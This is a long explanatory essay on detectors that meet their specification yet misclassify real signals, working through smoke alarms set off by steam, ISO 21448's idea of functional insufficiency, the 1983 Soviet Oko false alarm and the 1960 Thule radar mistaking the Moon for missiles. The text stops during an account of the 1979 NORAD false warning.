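# When detection systems work as designed and still misclassify what they detect

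## What does it mean for a detector to work correctly and still be wrong?

A detection system, such as a smoke alarm, an earthquake monitor, a missile-warning satellite or a car's pedestrian detector, measures a physical quantity and reports whether a particular event is taking place. It can report an event that is not happening even when there is no broken part, stray test data or operator error, which are the causes people tend to look for. In this kind of error, called a *fault-free misclassification*, the system processes a real signal as specified but gives it the wrong label. In 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite system reported missile launches when sunlight had reached its sensors.

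Repairs do not prevent such errors, because nothing is broken. We can see where the errors come from by following one measurement through a household smoke alarm, which is about the simplest detector there is.

### One measurement, step by step

A photoelectric smoke alarm holds a lamp and a photocell in a dark chamber, at an angle to each other, so that in clean air hardly any light reaches the photocell. When particles drift in, they scatter some of the light sideways and the photocell registers it. (The other common type, the ionization alarm, passes a tiny current through air and sounds when particles reduce it.)

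The *signal* is the physical quantity that reaches the sensor, here scattered light. The photocell turns it into a voltage, the *sensor reading*. The alarm cannot measure fire, so it measures particles and uses the reading as a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for the event. A *classifier* is any rule or trained model that turns measurements into a label. In this alarm, it compares the reading with a fixed threshold. If the reading is above the threshold, the *label* is "fire" and the *action* is a loud noise.

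| Step | A sofa smoulders | Someone takes a hot shower |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Fire | No fire |
| Signal | Light scattered by smoke particles | Light scattered by water droplets |
| Sensor reading | Voltage rises | Voltage rises |
| Proxy | Many particles in the chamber | Many particles in the chamber |
| Classifier | Reading exceeds threshold | Reading exceeds threshold |
| Label | "Fire" (true) | "Fire" (false) |
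| Action | Horn sounds | Horn sounds |

The alarm does the same thing in both columns from the sensor reading onward. Indiana Public Media's *The Steam Alarm* (2019) explains that steam is a cloud of tiny water droplets and smoke is a cloud of tiny bits of burnt matter, and the alarm responds to either kind of particle. *The performance of multi-sensors in fire and false alarm tests* (Chagger, 2018), a study for the British building-research organisation BRE, lists optical density, buoyancy and colour as properties of smoke, and notes that some of these overlap with those of steam, dust and aerosol sprays. In the three sets of British records that Chagger compared, steam caused between 2 and 10 percent of false fire alarms.

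A detector can misclassify what it detects even when every component meets its specification. *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms* (Cleary, 2016) describes how testers applied the 2012 edition of UL 217, the US manufacturing standard for smoke alarms. They put an alarm in a closed box with smoke from a smouldering cotton wick, and the alarm had to sound when the smoke blocked between 0.5 and 4 percent of a light beam per foot of its length. (Engineers call this blocking *obscuration*.) An alarm that sounds at 2 percent would pass. If the same alarm hangs in the hallway outside a bathroom, thick steam could also push the reading past 2 percent and set it off, even though the photocell is accurate, the comparison with the threshold is correct and the horn works.

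The fault is in the link between the proxy, airborne particles, and the event, fire. Particles are a good proxy as long as burning is what usually fills a room with them, and a shower breaks that link for ten minutes. Even among real fires, no single density of smoke amounts to "fire". Chagger exposed 35 detectors, each with an optical smoke sensor and a heat sensor, to ten kinds of test fire. The average obscuration when they sounded ranged from 0.16 decibels per metre in a hot, flaming fibreboard fire to 1.82 in a smouldering plastic one, a factor of about eleven.

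The choice of proxy also determines which harmless events cause false alarms. When Cleary toasted bread in a test room, the toast produced essentially no measurable obscuration. The photoelectric alarms in the room stayed silent, but ionization alarms there sounded.

### Fault, functional insufficiency and triggering condition

Car engineers have a vocabulary for this problem because driver-assistance systems run into it constantly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) set out the terms in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, so some of the wording may change.

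ISO 26262, an older companion standard to ISO 21448, deals with *faults*. A fault is a broken part, or hardware or software that departs from its specification. ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures, such as a chip that burns out, and systematic failures, such as a programming error present in every copy of the product. Its aim is "functional safety", the absence of unreasonable risk from a malfunctioning electrical or electronic system.

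ISO wrote the newer standard because some systems behave dangerously even when no such fault is present. These are typically systems that rely on sensors to build a picture of their surroundings, and ISO singles out machine learning as an area where the problem matters. The standard's central term is *functional insufficiency*, which has two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers wrote down. For example, a car cannot properly process an uncommon road sign that is missing from its specification. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Under ISO's definition, either one counts only if, when some circumstance activates it, it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to catch foreseeable misuse.

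That circumstance is the *triggering condition*. In ISO's own example, an automatic emergency brake misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and slows the car on a highway. The insufficiency is in the braking system, for instance in its classification algorithm, and may remain there for years. The triggering condition is whatever outside the system made this sign, on this road, look like the back of a car. Harm requires both, so a system can drive many miles without its insufficiency causing any.

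In the bathroom case, the insufficiency is a rule that responds to particles whatever they consist of, and the triggering condition is steam at the alarm. Cleary (2004), in *Residential Nuisance Source Characteristics for Smoke Alarm Testing*, found that nuisance alarms in homes depended on the properties and concentration of the airborne particles, the alarm's position, and the air flow that carries the particles to it. A hot shower may not set off the alarm when the door is closed, but is more likely to when the door is open and the alarm is just outside.

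ISO limited its standard to road vehicles and left out systems, such as airbags, for which engineers already have trusted methods. Applying its terms to smoke alarms or satellites is therefore an extension, though a fairly natural one. A nuisance smoke alarm can meet the standard's requirement of harm even when its immediate result is only noise. *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, a 2024 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions studies in which people who have repeated nuisance alarms tend to disable their devices. The harm then comes later, when there is a real fire and no working alarm.

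### Built to specification, and specified for the world

Engineers *verify* a product by checking that it matches its specification. They *validate* it by checking that the specification suits the world in which people will use it. ISO describes validation as assurance, based on examination and tests, that a system will meet its acceptance criteria with enough confidence. Those criteria concern risk, such as a tolerable number of accidents per kilometre derived from traffic statistics, so conforming to a design document is not enough to meet them.

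The recent history of smoke alarms shows how far the two can diverge. Cleary, who works at NIST, tested 45 models from seven manufacturers in the smoke box. In 44 of them the alarm sounded within the range that the 2012 edition of UL 217 allowed. As far as the smoke box goes, that is successful verification. Cleary then tried the same models in a full-sized room against three new tests from the 2015 edition:

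- with flaming polyurethane foam, the alarm must sound by the time obscuration reaches 5 percent per foot;
- with smouldering polyurethane foam, it must sound by 12 percent per foot;
- with hamburgers under a broiler, it must stay silent up to and including 1.5 percent per foot.

None of the 45 models met all three. No photoelectric model sounded in time in every run with flaming foam. Nine of the 14 pure ionization models never sounded in time with smouldering foam, by Cleary's estimate of the limit. He had to adjust that estimate because the smoke in his tests fell outside the profile that the standard prescribes.

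The alarms worked as specified in both the smoke box and the test room, but the specification no longer matched the average living room. Polyurethane foam is a major component of modern upholstery, and its smoke differs from the smoke in the older standard's test fires. The forty-fifth model, by contrast, failed the smoke box test and also stayed silent in every room test. Judging by its six units, that model had an ordinary fault, which verification was enough to expose.

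Engineers derive verification tests from the specification, so even careful verification cannot expose a condition that the specification omits. Revising the specification helps only with the conditions that the revisers think to add. The new edition of UL 217 took effect in mid-2024. When NIST researchers cooked bacon, toast and grilled cheese under smoke alarms that met it, those alarms were about as prone to false alarms as the older ones. The new edition's only nuisance test uses hamburgers and does not cover shower steam.

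### What a threshold can and cannot fix

Making the alarm less sensitive is a natural response to the steam problem, but reducing one kind of error can increase another. A detector that compares a reading with a threshold can raise a *false alarm*, which reports an event that did not happen, or *miss* an event that did. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015), a paper from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, illustrates both errors with an imaginary cargo scanner. The scanner flags 90 of 100 items that hold explosives and 500 of 10,000 harmless items, so it misses 10 percent of threats and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless items. (How far an operator should trust any one alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how common explosives are among the items scanned.) Cazares notes that lowering the threshold catches more threats but also causes more false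 alarms.

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows the tradeoff. Five fires produce peak readings of 1.2, 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 5.0 percent per foot. Five harmless kitchen events produce 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.2. The last column adds a sixth harmless event, a burst of steam that peaks at 6.0.

| Threshold | Fires missed | False alarms, kitchen only | False alarms, with steam |
|---|---|---|---|
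| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With only the kitchen to consider, choosing a threshold involves a tradeoff. Someone who fears fire more than nuisance alarms will set it low, and 1.6 is a reasonable compromise. Real kitchens present a similar tradeoff. In *Smoke Alarm Performance*, Cleary and Chernovsky (2013) found that the alarms with the most sensitive ionization chambers gave more nuisance alarms across all the cooking activities they tried.

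No threshold lets the alarm detect any of the five fires in the table and ignore steam, because steam gives a higher reading than all of them. Any threshold high enough to ignore the steam misses every fire. Adding an upper limit, so that very high readings do not count, would not help much, since the reading from steam passes through the lower values as it rises. A more precise photocell would not help much either, because it would only measure the droplets more precisely. To separate steam from fire, a designer needs to measure another quantity or use a different rule.

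This happened in Cleary's 2016 tests. In all three runs with each source, five of the photoelectric models sounded for hamburgers at or below 1.5 percent per foot but were still silent for flaming foam at 5 percent. At those densities, the harmless source produced the stronger response. Some of the gap may come from delay, because foam burns fast and smoke needs time to enter the chamber. But lowering these models' sensitivity would have delayed their response to the foam even more, and raising it would have made the nuisance alarms from the hamburgers worse.

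### Which errors qualify

An incident counts as a fault-free misclassification if it meets four requirements.

1. The signal was real. Some physical quantity from the outside world reached the sensor.
2. The processing met its specification. Hardware and software did what their designers had laid down.
3. The label was false.
4. The specification left out the condition that mattered.

The steam alarm meets all the conditions. A simulated attack loaded into a live warning system doesn't, because there is no real signal, and neither does a failed computer chip, because the processing departs from its specification. Whether a label is false is harder to judge, because it depends on what the label claims. An alarm that sounds for burnt toast is right if it means "there is smoke" but wrong if it means "leave the house". Amy Mensch of NIST illustrates the difficulty by calling cooking "almost a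 fire". It is sensible to interpret the label by the action it triggers. A horn loud enough to wake a sleeping family is meant to warn of a fire, so on this reading the alarm is wrong about burnt toast.

The requirement about the omitted condition excludes errors that the designers accepted in advance. If the buyers of Cazares's scanner agree to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a harmless suitcase that falls within that 5 percent is an error they have already accepted. The designers may still have known about the omitted condition. ISO states that a gap in a specification can be known or unknown, and steam is a well-known one. NFPA Journal (2022) reports that the US fire-alarm code, NFPA 72, forbids smoke alarms within 36 inches of the door to a bathroom with a shower or tub, unless the alarm is listed for such places. This placement rule keeps alarms away from steam without changing how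 they detect smoke.

One could object that a specification that ignores steam is itself a fault, so a detector built to it is not "fault-free". ISO 21448 largely concedes this in its introduction, which says that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted "as systematic faults", since they are built into the design and appear in every copy. It treats them separately because they call for different measures. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume that the intended functionality is safe and guard against departures from it. That assumption fails when the specification has a gap, so ISO 21448 provides complementary measures.

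The reply is practical and does not settle how anyone ought to use the word "fault", but it seems a good enough reason to keep the distinction. Engineers look for programming errors by comparing the code with the requirements. No amount of that will reveal a condition missing from the requirements. To find one, they have to compare the requirements with what the detector will encounter, such as bathrooms, highways or sunlit clouds.

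Whether an error is a malfunction depends on what counts as the specification. If a smoke alarm's specification were "sound when there is a fire and at no other time", every false alarm would be a malfunction, and no alarm could work correctly and still be wrong. ISO avoids this by defining intended behaviour as what the developer considers normal, given the inherent limits of the components and the technology. A manufacturer could abuse this definition by writing a narrow specification and then declaring every embarrassing result fault-free. When a fault-free system makes an error, the error lies in the design's assumptions, and the people who made those assumptions may still be to blame for them.

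## How did a satellite system take sunlight for missiles in 1983?

Oko, the Soviet Union's first satellite system for detecting missile launches, detected them by the infrared light from burning rocket fuel. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, it reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles, when in fact it had launched none. The usual explanation is that clouds reflected sunlight into one satellite's telescope. This is plausible, but less certain than most retellings suggest.

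### Looking for a flame against black space

Soviet radars could pick up incoming warheads only after the warheads rose above the horizon, which gave the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to respond. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that satellites could extend this to about 30 minutes, because they can detect a missile while its engines are still burning. But the sunlit Earth is also bright in the infrared, so light reflected from clouds or the ground can hide a missile's exhaust plume or look like one.

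Oko's designers dealt with this partly through their choice of orbit. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, puts the orbit's lowest point at about 600 kilometres above the Earth and its highest at about 39,700. A satellite on such an orbit goes round twice a day and spends most of its time near the top, where it moves slowly. (Forden and colleagues give a highest point of 32,000 kilometres, but an orbit of that size would take less than ten hours.)

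Once a day the satellite reached its highest point over northern Europe. From there the US missile fields lay at the edge of the Earth's disc, so the telescope looked across them at a shallow, or *grazing*, angle. A missile that climbed out of the lower atmosphere would stand out against black space. Podvig calculates that this works when the satellite is less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's engines burn out. Each satellite was in position for about six hours a day, so a constant watch required at least four. The full design had nine, mainly so that several could watch the same area and sunlight would be less likely to blind them all at once. The Soviet Union had seven working satellites in 1982 and did not reach nine until 1987.

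The choice of wavelength also helped screen out reflected sunlight. Forden and colleagues believe that the sensors were tuned to infrared light at either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in a missile's exhaust glow strongly at 2.7 micrometres, and carbon dioxide also glows strongly at 4.3. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb light at these wavelengths. Sunlight reflected off a low cloud crosses this air on the way down and again on the way up, and a grazing view makes the upward path very long, so little of the light should reach the satellite.

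The air also hides a missile's plume at these wavelengths. A sensor working at 2.7 micrometres cannot detect a missile below 10 to 15 kilometres, and one working at 4.3 micrometres cannot detect it below 30 to 40. The designers accepted missing about the first minute of a missile's flight to reduce false alarms, so they clearly knew that reflected sunlight could cause them.

The satellites sent their images directly to Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow. A computer there decided whether a bright spot was a launch, and the designers were particularly proud of automating this decision. Little is publicly known about the rule it used, but the rule in comparable American satellites gives some idea of it. That rule uses a bright spot that behaves like a missile's plume as a proxy for a launch. As Forden and colleagues describe it, a filter removes the slowly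 varying part of the background and keeps any spot whose brightness exceeds a threshold. The system then compares each spot with the same one-kilometre square ten seconds earlier and later, since a real missile will usually have moved to another square in that time, while most natural glints will have moved little.

### The night of 26 September

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15 that night. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs and regularly worked 12-hour shifts to keep up with the system. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, says he was covering for a sick colleague.

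Shortly after midnight, a satellite called Cosmos 1382 took over watching the United States as it reached the top of its orbit. Northern Europe lay in darkness beneath it, while the missile fields at the far edge of Earth's visible disc were in daylight. A siren sounded in the control room, and the console showed a launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. It also showed the figure "3", the computer's highest reliability grade for a warning.

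Petrov later told the American journalist David Hoffman that he and his staff were in shock for 15 seconds. The Sun Journal, an American newspaper, reports that he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work. The computer then reported more launches, for a total of five.

Petrov tried to check the warning. According to Chatham House, readings from other Oko satellites matched it, but bad weather ruled out visual confirmation. Less than five minutes after the first alert, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he concluded that the warning was false. He called his superiors to tell them, then had to wait until the missiles would have arrived to find out whether he was right.

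### One sun, five launches

Forden and colleagues reconstructed what the satellite may have detected. They suppose there were scattered clouds high above Malmstrom. Clouds usually reflect sunlight in every direction, so only a little goes towards any one satellite. In *specular* reflection, a surface acts like a mirror and sends most of the light one way. They argue that near the autumnal equinox, the sun could line up with the missile fields and the satellite so that the clouds reflected light this way, which would have sent many times more of it into the telescope.

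The height of the clouds would have made things worse, because most of the absorbing gas is in the lower atmosphere and light reflected from a high cloud avoids most of the absorption that the designers relied on. They had chosen the grazing view to suppress reflected sunlight, but in this alignment it would have greatly increased the reflection.

This also explains how one cause could produce five reports. The satellite, the Earth and the clouds were all moving, so one cloud after another came into position and began to shine. A program that looks for bright spots counts each spot in a new place as a new launch. The same sun and viewing angle produced all five warnings, so the later ones gave little independent support to the first.

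Forden and colleagues call their account a "guess" and speculation based on their analysis. They worked from the satellite's orbit and the sun's position, and they offer no weather record showing that high clouds were present. If Chatham House is right that other satellites gave matching readings, that would also be a problem for the reflection account, because a mirror-like reflection aimed at one satellite should miss the others. Forden and colleagues' account involves only Cosmos 1382, and Russia Matters likewise traces the alarm to that satellite alone.

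### Does the hour fit?

In their reconstruction, Forden and colleagues write that a line drawn from Cosmos 1382 to Malmstrom and continued into space would have met the sun at the moment the siren sounded. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also places the alignment shortly after midnight, Moscow time.

Moscow was ten hours ahead of Montana, so it was shortly after 2 p.m. on 25 September at Malmstrom. Both places were on summer time, so by the sun it was only about 1 p.m. there. A rough calculation for that date and latitude puts the sun about 40 degrees above the horizon, a little west of south.

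On a map, the satellite, the missile field and the sun were close to a single line, because the shortest route from Montana to northern Europe starts towards the north-northeast and the sun was to the south-southwest.

Seen from Malmstrom, Cosmos 1382 was about 12 degrees above the northern horizon, while the sun was 40 degrees up on the opposite side of the sky. A straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom continues into the ground, so it could not reach the sun. A flat, level mirror at Malmstrom would not have reflected sunlight to the satellite either, because light that arrives at 40 degrees also leaves at 40 degrees and would have passed well above it. To reach the satellite, the light would have had to bounce off a surface tilted by about 14 degrees.

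Other descriptions of the problem involve a low sun. Hendrickx writes in *EKS*, a history of Russia's warning satellites, that the setting sun could easily blind Oko. Forden and colleagues themselves note that for a satellite with a similar grazing view from above the equator, the sun comes close to the line of sight at sunrise and sunset. But on the afternoon of the alarm, sunset in Montana was still about five hours away, and by then the sun would have been in the west, not opposite northern Europe.

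The reported hour therefore fits the explanation that sunlit clouds caused the alarm, but not the exact alignment in the reconstruction. A strong glint towards the north is still possible, because cloud tops are uneven and the ice crystals in them can tilt. A level cloud well over a thousand kilometres farther north, in Canada, could have reflected the sun towards the satellite because the sun was lower and the satellite higher there, but the system reported launches from Malmstrom.

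### Software that could not cope

Two years after the joint article, Podvig relayed an explanation that the alarm occurred because the software was "unable to cope with sun reflections properly". This is compatible with the earlier account that reflected sunlight reached the sensor, and it adds why the system did not reject it. The software explanation also does not depend on the exact position of the sun.

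There is good evidence that Oko was unfinished. Russia Matters reports that the system entered service in late 1982 although it was not fully ready. Podvig found that only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a package that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were destroyed this way before engineers removed the packages in 1983. Podvig adds that the program had software problems, which continued after the system went on combat duty.

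Oko was also new, so it had had little time to encounter unusual conditions. PBS suggests the alignment may have been the first of its kind since the system became operational, but adds that it is hard to know whether the effect was a complete surprise.

### How cleanly does the case qualify?

Two of the four requirements for a fault-free misclassification are fairly easy to establish. The label was false, since there were no missiles. The signal was very probably real, since the explanations agree that sunlight reached the infrared sensor, though they differ about its path.

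It is much harder to say whether the processing met its specification. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reports that Oko already had a program for filtering out reflections from clouds, and that this program failed. A coding error may have stopped the program from rejecting bright reflections as its specification required. That would be an ordinary software fault, and the system would not have been working as designed. Alternatively, the program may have correctly rejected the dim, diffuse reflections its designers expected but let a much brighter one through. In ISO's terms, the filter would then have had a functional insufficiency, and the position of the sun, the clouds and the satellite would have been the triggering condition.

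The published accounts do not establish which of these happened, and "unable to cope" could describe either. The people best placed to know also had reasons to keep quiet. Petrov said in 2004 that decorating him would have meant blaming someone, above all the eminent scientists who had designed the system. He believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat by calling the alarm a human error.

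The remaining requirement is that the specification left out the condition that mattered. The designers had certainly thought about sunlight, because they chose the orbit, the number of satellites and probably the wavelength with it in mind. But they seem to have left out a reflection strong enough to get past all these measures. This omission is narrower than the smoke-alarm standard's omission of shower steam.

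The 1983 alarm is therefore probably a case of fault-free misclassification, though a less clear-cut one than its fame might suggest. The doubt comes mainly from the state of the software. Oko was not a mature system with a published specification, so it is much harder to tell a coding error from an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

### What Petrov relied on

Petrov gave several reasons for disbelieving the computer, mainly that it reported only five missiles. He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. He also found it odd that they all came from a single base. He based this reasoning on what he knew about how a country would try to destroy another country's missiles before they could be used, not on the satellite's measurements.

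He also mistrusted the system. Chatham House reports that he had been debugging the main computer for several weeks. The reliability grade of "3" made him more suspicious, because he thought the system could not technically have reached its highest level in those conditions. Someone who knew the system less well might have trusted it because of that grade.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars, which Petrov considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because if satellites gave about 30 minutes of warning and radars about 15, the radars would also have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov made his judgement in under five minutes, before the radars could confirm that he was right.

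Petrov never claimed to have been certain. He said afterwards that he had put the odds at "50/50", and described a funny feeling in his gut. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who met him occasionally, thought Petrov's background mattered because nobody had trained him to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final.

### Could the alarm have started a war?

There is reason to doubt that Petrov's report prevented a launch, although many retellings describe him as the man who saved the world.

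It isn't clear how far the alarm travelled. Russia Matters and Peace Magazine both report that the computer sent it automatically to the General Staff, the top of the military command. If so, Petrov could not have stopped the alarm from reaching them and could only advise them on whether to believe it. Both accounts draw on Hoffman's reporting, so they are not independent confirmation. Forden and colleagues say only that automatic forwarding is possible, since Petrov recalled that the General Staff seemed to be calling him for more information. According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the defence website GlobalSecurity, the alarm went no further than the warning system's own command post, but the list gives no source for this.

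Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, doubts that the alarm could have led to a launch. He argues that the danger of such events can be understood only in the light of nuclear doctrine, operations and command. The Soviet Union had built its forces to survive an attack and then retaliate. In the 1980s it was moving towards *launch under attack*, in which some missiles would leave while others were already being hit. Even then, commanders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. On this view, the Soviet Union did not practise *launch on warning*, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack.

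If everyone had believed the alarm, the most drastic result would have been a "preliminary command", which would have prepared the missile forces to receive a launch order without launching anything. At least three levels of command stood above the satellite centre, and officers at one of them would probably have recognised the error. Hendrickx agrees that someone higher up could well have called off the alarm once the radars failed to confirm it.

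Blair was much more alarmed, and said on American television that the incident was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He thought relations had become so bad that the whole Soviet system, not only its leaders, expected an attack and was geared to retaliate very quickly. Three weeks before the false alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that they took for an American spy plane, killing 269 people. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, worried that a confirmed warning might have persuaded the leadership to strike first.

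Chatham House accepts that the Soviet posture was probably launch under attack, yet concludes that the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation, and these views are hard to combine. The system's history also gives some reason for caution. Podvig himself notes that the Soviet planners who developed the idea of a combined radar and satellite network in 1972 wanted it to make launch on warning possible.

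The argument from doctrine is strongest on what the Soviet military would have done if it had followed its procedures. For a launch, several levels of command would have had to believe in a five-missile attack that radar had not detected, and then depart from their own plans. Blair and Kalugin worried that frightened people might do just that, and no study of procedures can rule it out. A preliminary command would also have been dangerous, because it would have brought a nervous military one step closer to firing. Petrov seems to have removed a serious risk, but there is little evidence that a launch would have followed if he had confirmed the alarm.

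### The repairs

In March 1984 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546, a warning satellite for a *geostationary* orbit, in which a satellite circles above the equator at the same rate as the Earth rotates and so stays over the same spot. By May it was in position over the Atlantic. Forden and colleagues regard it as a backup against reflections, because it gave the system a second view of the missile fields from a very different direction. A cloud that reflects sunlight towards northern Europe is unlikely to reflect it towards the equator at the same moment.

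Podvig points out that the new satellite was the same model as the others and had the same grazing view of the missile fields, so direct sunlight and reflections could blind it too. It offered protection because the two views would rarely fail together. Forden and colleagues go further and state that at least one view would certainly be free of reflections at any moment. Elsewhere in the same article they say only that simultaneous false alarms are much less likely, which is easier to defend.

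The 1983 alarm was also probably not the reason for the launch, though it may have made the project more urgent. Podvig reports that the Soviet Union had registered this orbital position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and had planned to start using it in 1982. The satellite could also watch the missile fields all day, so the system would still have some coverage if the satellites on the long orbits failed.

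Engineers also rewrote the system's program to filter out reflections more effectively, according to Russia Matters. Forden and colleagues mention changes to the hardware too. Neither account describes the new filtering rule.

The Soviet Oko satellites sent essentially all their data to the ground for processing, while American satellites discarded most of the natural background in orbit and sent down only about half a percent of what they collected. Oko's engineers could therefore keep a detailed record of how clouds and sunlight look to an infrared sensor and use it to design better filters. By 2000 they had more than 15 years of such observations.

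## How do other false missile warnings compare?

The United States had a false alarm from a natural signal 23 years before the Soviet one, when a new radar in Greenland misclassified echoes from the Moon as a missile threat. Exercise data set off another false warning in 1979, a failing computer chip caused several in 1980, and a research rocket alarmed Russia in 1995. In 2018, a person in Hawaii sent out a false alert with no sensor involved. The error entered at a different point in each case, which largely determines what could have prevented it.

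### The Moon over Thule

The US Air Force built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) to give at least 15 minutes' notice of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Its first site, near Thule in northwestern Greenland, began operating around 1 October 1960. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official military study, describes four fixed antennas, each 400 feet wide. Each antenna sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A computer could estimate an object's path and where it would land from its position and speed in these beams.

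On 5 October the site detected the rising Moon in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. The display at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, went to alarm level five, the highest at the time.

A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse of radio waves and timing the echo. An echo from 5,000 kilometres away takes about 33 milliseconds to return. ArmsNet, an online catalogue of military equipment, lists 27 pulses a second for this radar, or one every 37 milliseconds, so an echo from that distance arrives just before the next pulse leaves. (The figure may describe the radar after a modernisation in 1971, but any pulse rate suited to that range would cause the same problem.)

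The Moon is about 386,000 kilometres away, and a radar echo from it takes 2.6 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent 69 more pulses. If all the pulses are alike, the receiver cannot match the echo to the pulse that produced it, and a simple timer measures the delay from the latest one. The measured distance is then the true distance minus a whole multiple of about 5,550 kilometres, the farthest an object can be for its echo to return before the next pulse. Subtracting 69 times that distance from 386,000 kilometres leaves about 2,900, well within the radar's range. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, likewise explains that the echoes looked exactly like those from much nearer missiles. Holmes worked out the cause that night from a description over the telephone.

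The Moon is large enough to return a strong radar echo despite its distance. For an object of a given size, the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance. The Moon was about 80 times farther away than the radar's maximum range, which weakens its echo about 40 million times. But the Moon's disc covers more than nine million square kilometres, while a warhead might present one square metre. Even if the Moon reflects only a few percent of the radio waves that hit it, its echo would be thousands of times stronger than that of a warhead at the edge of the radar's range.

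### Why nothing rejected the echoes

According to Ray, the Air Force required the builders in 1957 to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. His summary of the requirement does not mention the Moon.

The original plan also included tracking radars, which would follow individual objects and so reduce false alarms. The Air Force had left them out of Thule's first phase to save money. Construction of the site's first tracking radar began that same October and finished in July 1961.

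The echoes did not behave like those from missiles. In the memoir *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a technician who worked on Thule's tracking radar, says that their angles, speeds and Doppler shifts did not fit the computer's model of a threat. (A *Doppler shift* is the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the radar.) A rough calculation supports him. The Earth's rotation and the Moon's motion change the distance between Thule and the Moon by less than 200 metres a second, while a long-range missile travels at several kilometres a second. The Moon also climbs less than four degrees an hour at that latitude, so it should have taken nearly an hour to get from one fan to the other. That makes Ray's figure of 20 minutes puzzling, but a missile would have taken a few minutes at most.

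McManus explains that the number of echoes overwhelmed the computer, which still sent out thousands of threat warnings. Ray doesn't mention an overload, but reports that the computer predicted no points of impact and that NORAD's staff therefore treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues agree in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, and add that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers, also treated the alarm as false.

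Engineers at RCA, which built the system, then designed a filter called the "Moon Gater". McManus recalls that operators switched it on whenever they expected the Moon to rise in one of the radar's sectors. It shifted the receiver to a different frequency every 1.5 seconds. He mentions only the receiver, but the method makes sense if the transmitter changed frequency too. A missile's echo returns within a few hundredths of a second, nearly always before the next shift. The Moon's echo returns after one or two shifts, when the receiver is tuned to another frequency.

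The filter identified the Moon's echo by its 2.6-second delay, the one property that no missile within range could share. Ray calls the filter a permanent fix, which it was for the Moon's echoes, but artificial satellites and their fragments soon caused false alarms too. Satellites orbit so much closer that their echoes return too quickly for the filter to remove, so engineers had to install another modification in July 1961.

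### Was the radar "99.9 percent" certain?

Many retellings add that the system reported an attack with near certainty. Wright (2015) puts the figure at 99.9 percent in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, but does not give a source. History News Network's *A History of Nuclear False Alarms* repeats the figure as the chance that a salvo of missiles was crossing the Atlantic.

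Neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues mention a percentage in their accounts of the alarm. Ray lists the main items on NORAD's display, including predicted impact areas, the minutes until the next impact and the alarm level, but not a probability of attack. His list is incomplete, so the omission does not disprove the 99.9 percent figure. Someone may have turned "the highest alarm level" into a number, though that is a guess. Without a document from the time, the figure is best left out.

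Other details vary just as much. *4-Minute Nightmare*, a newspaper article from a little over a year later, says the radar reported one missile, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says it reported dozens. Time describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, and McManus says NORAD closed the doors of its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain for several hours. But according to Ray, NORAD worked from a three-storey building at an air base in Colorado Springs in 1960. McManus worked with the radar equipment and is a better witness on that than on events in Colorado.

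### Two warnings without a signal

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, a military assistant telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, Brzezinski heard that the number was 2,200. In a third, one minute before he meant to call the president, he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked with Brzezinski. By the time of the third call, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, though Carter was not on board.

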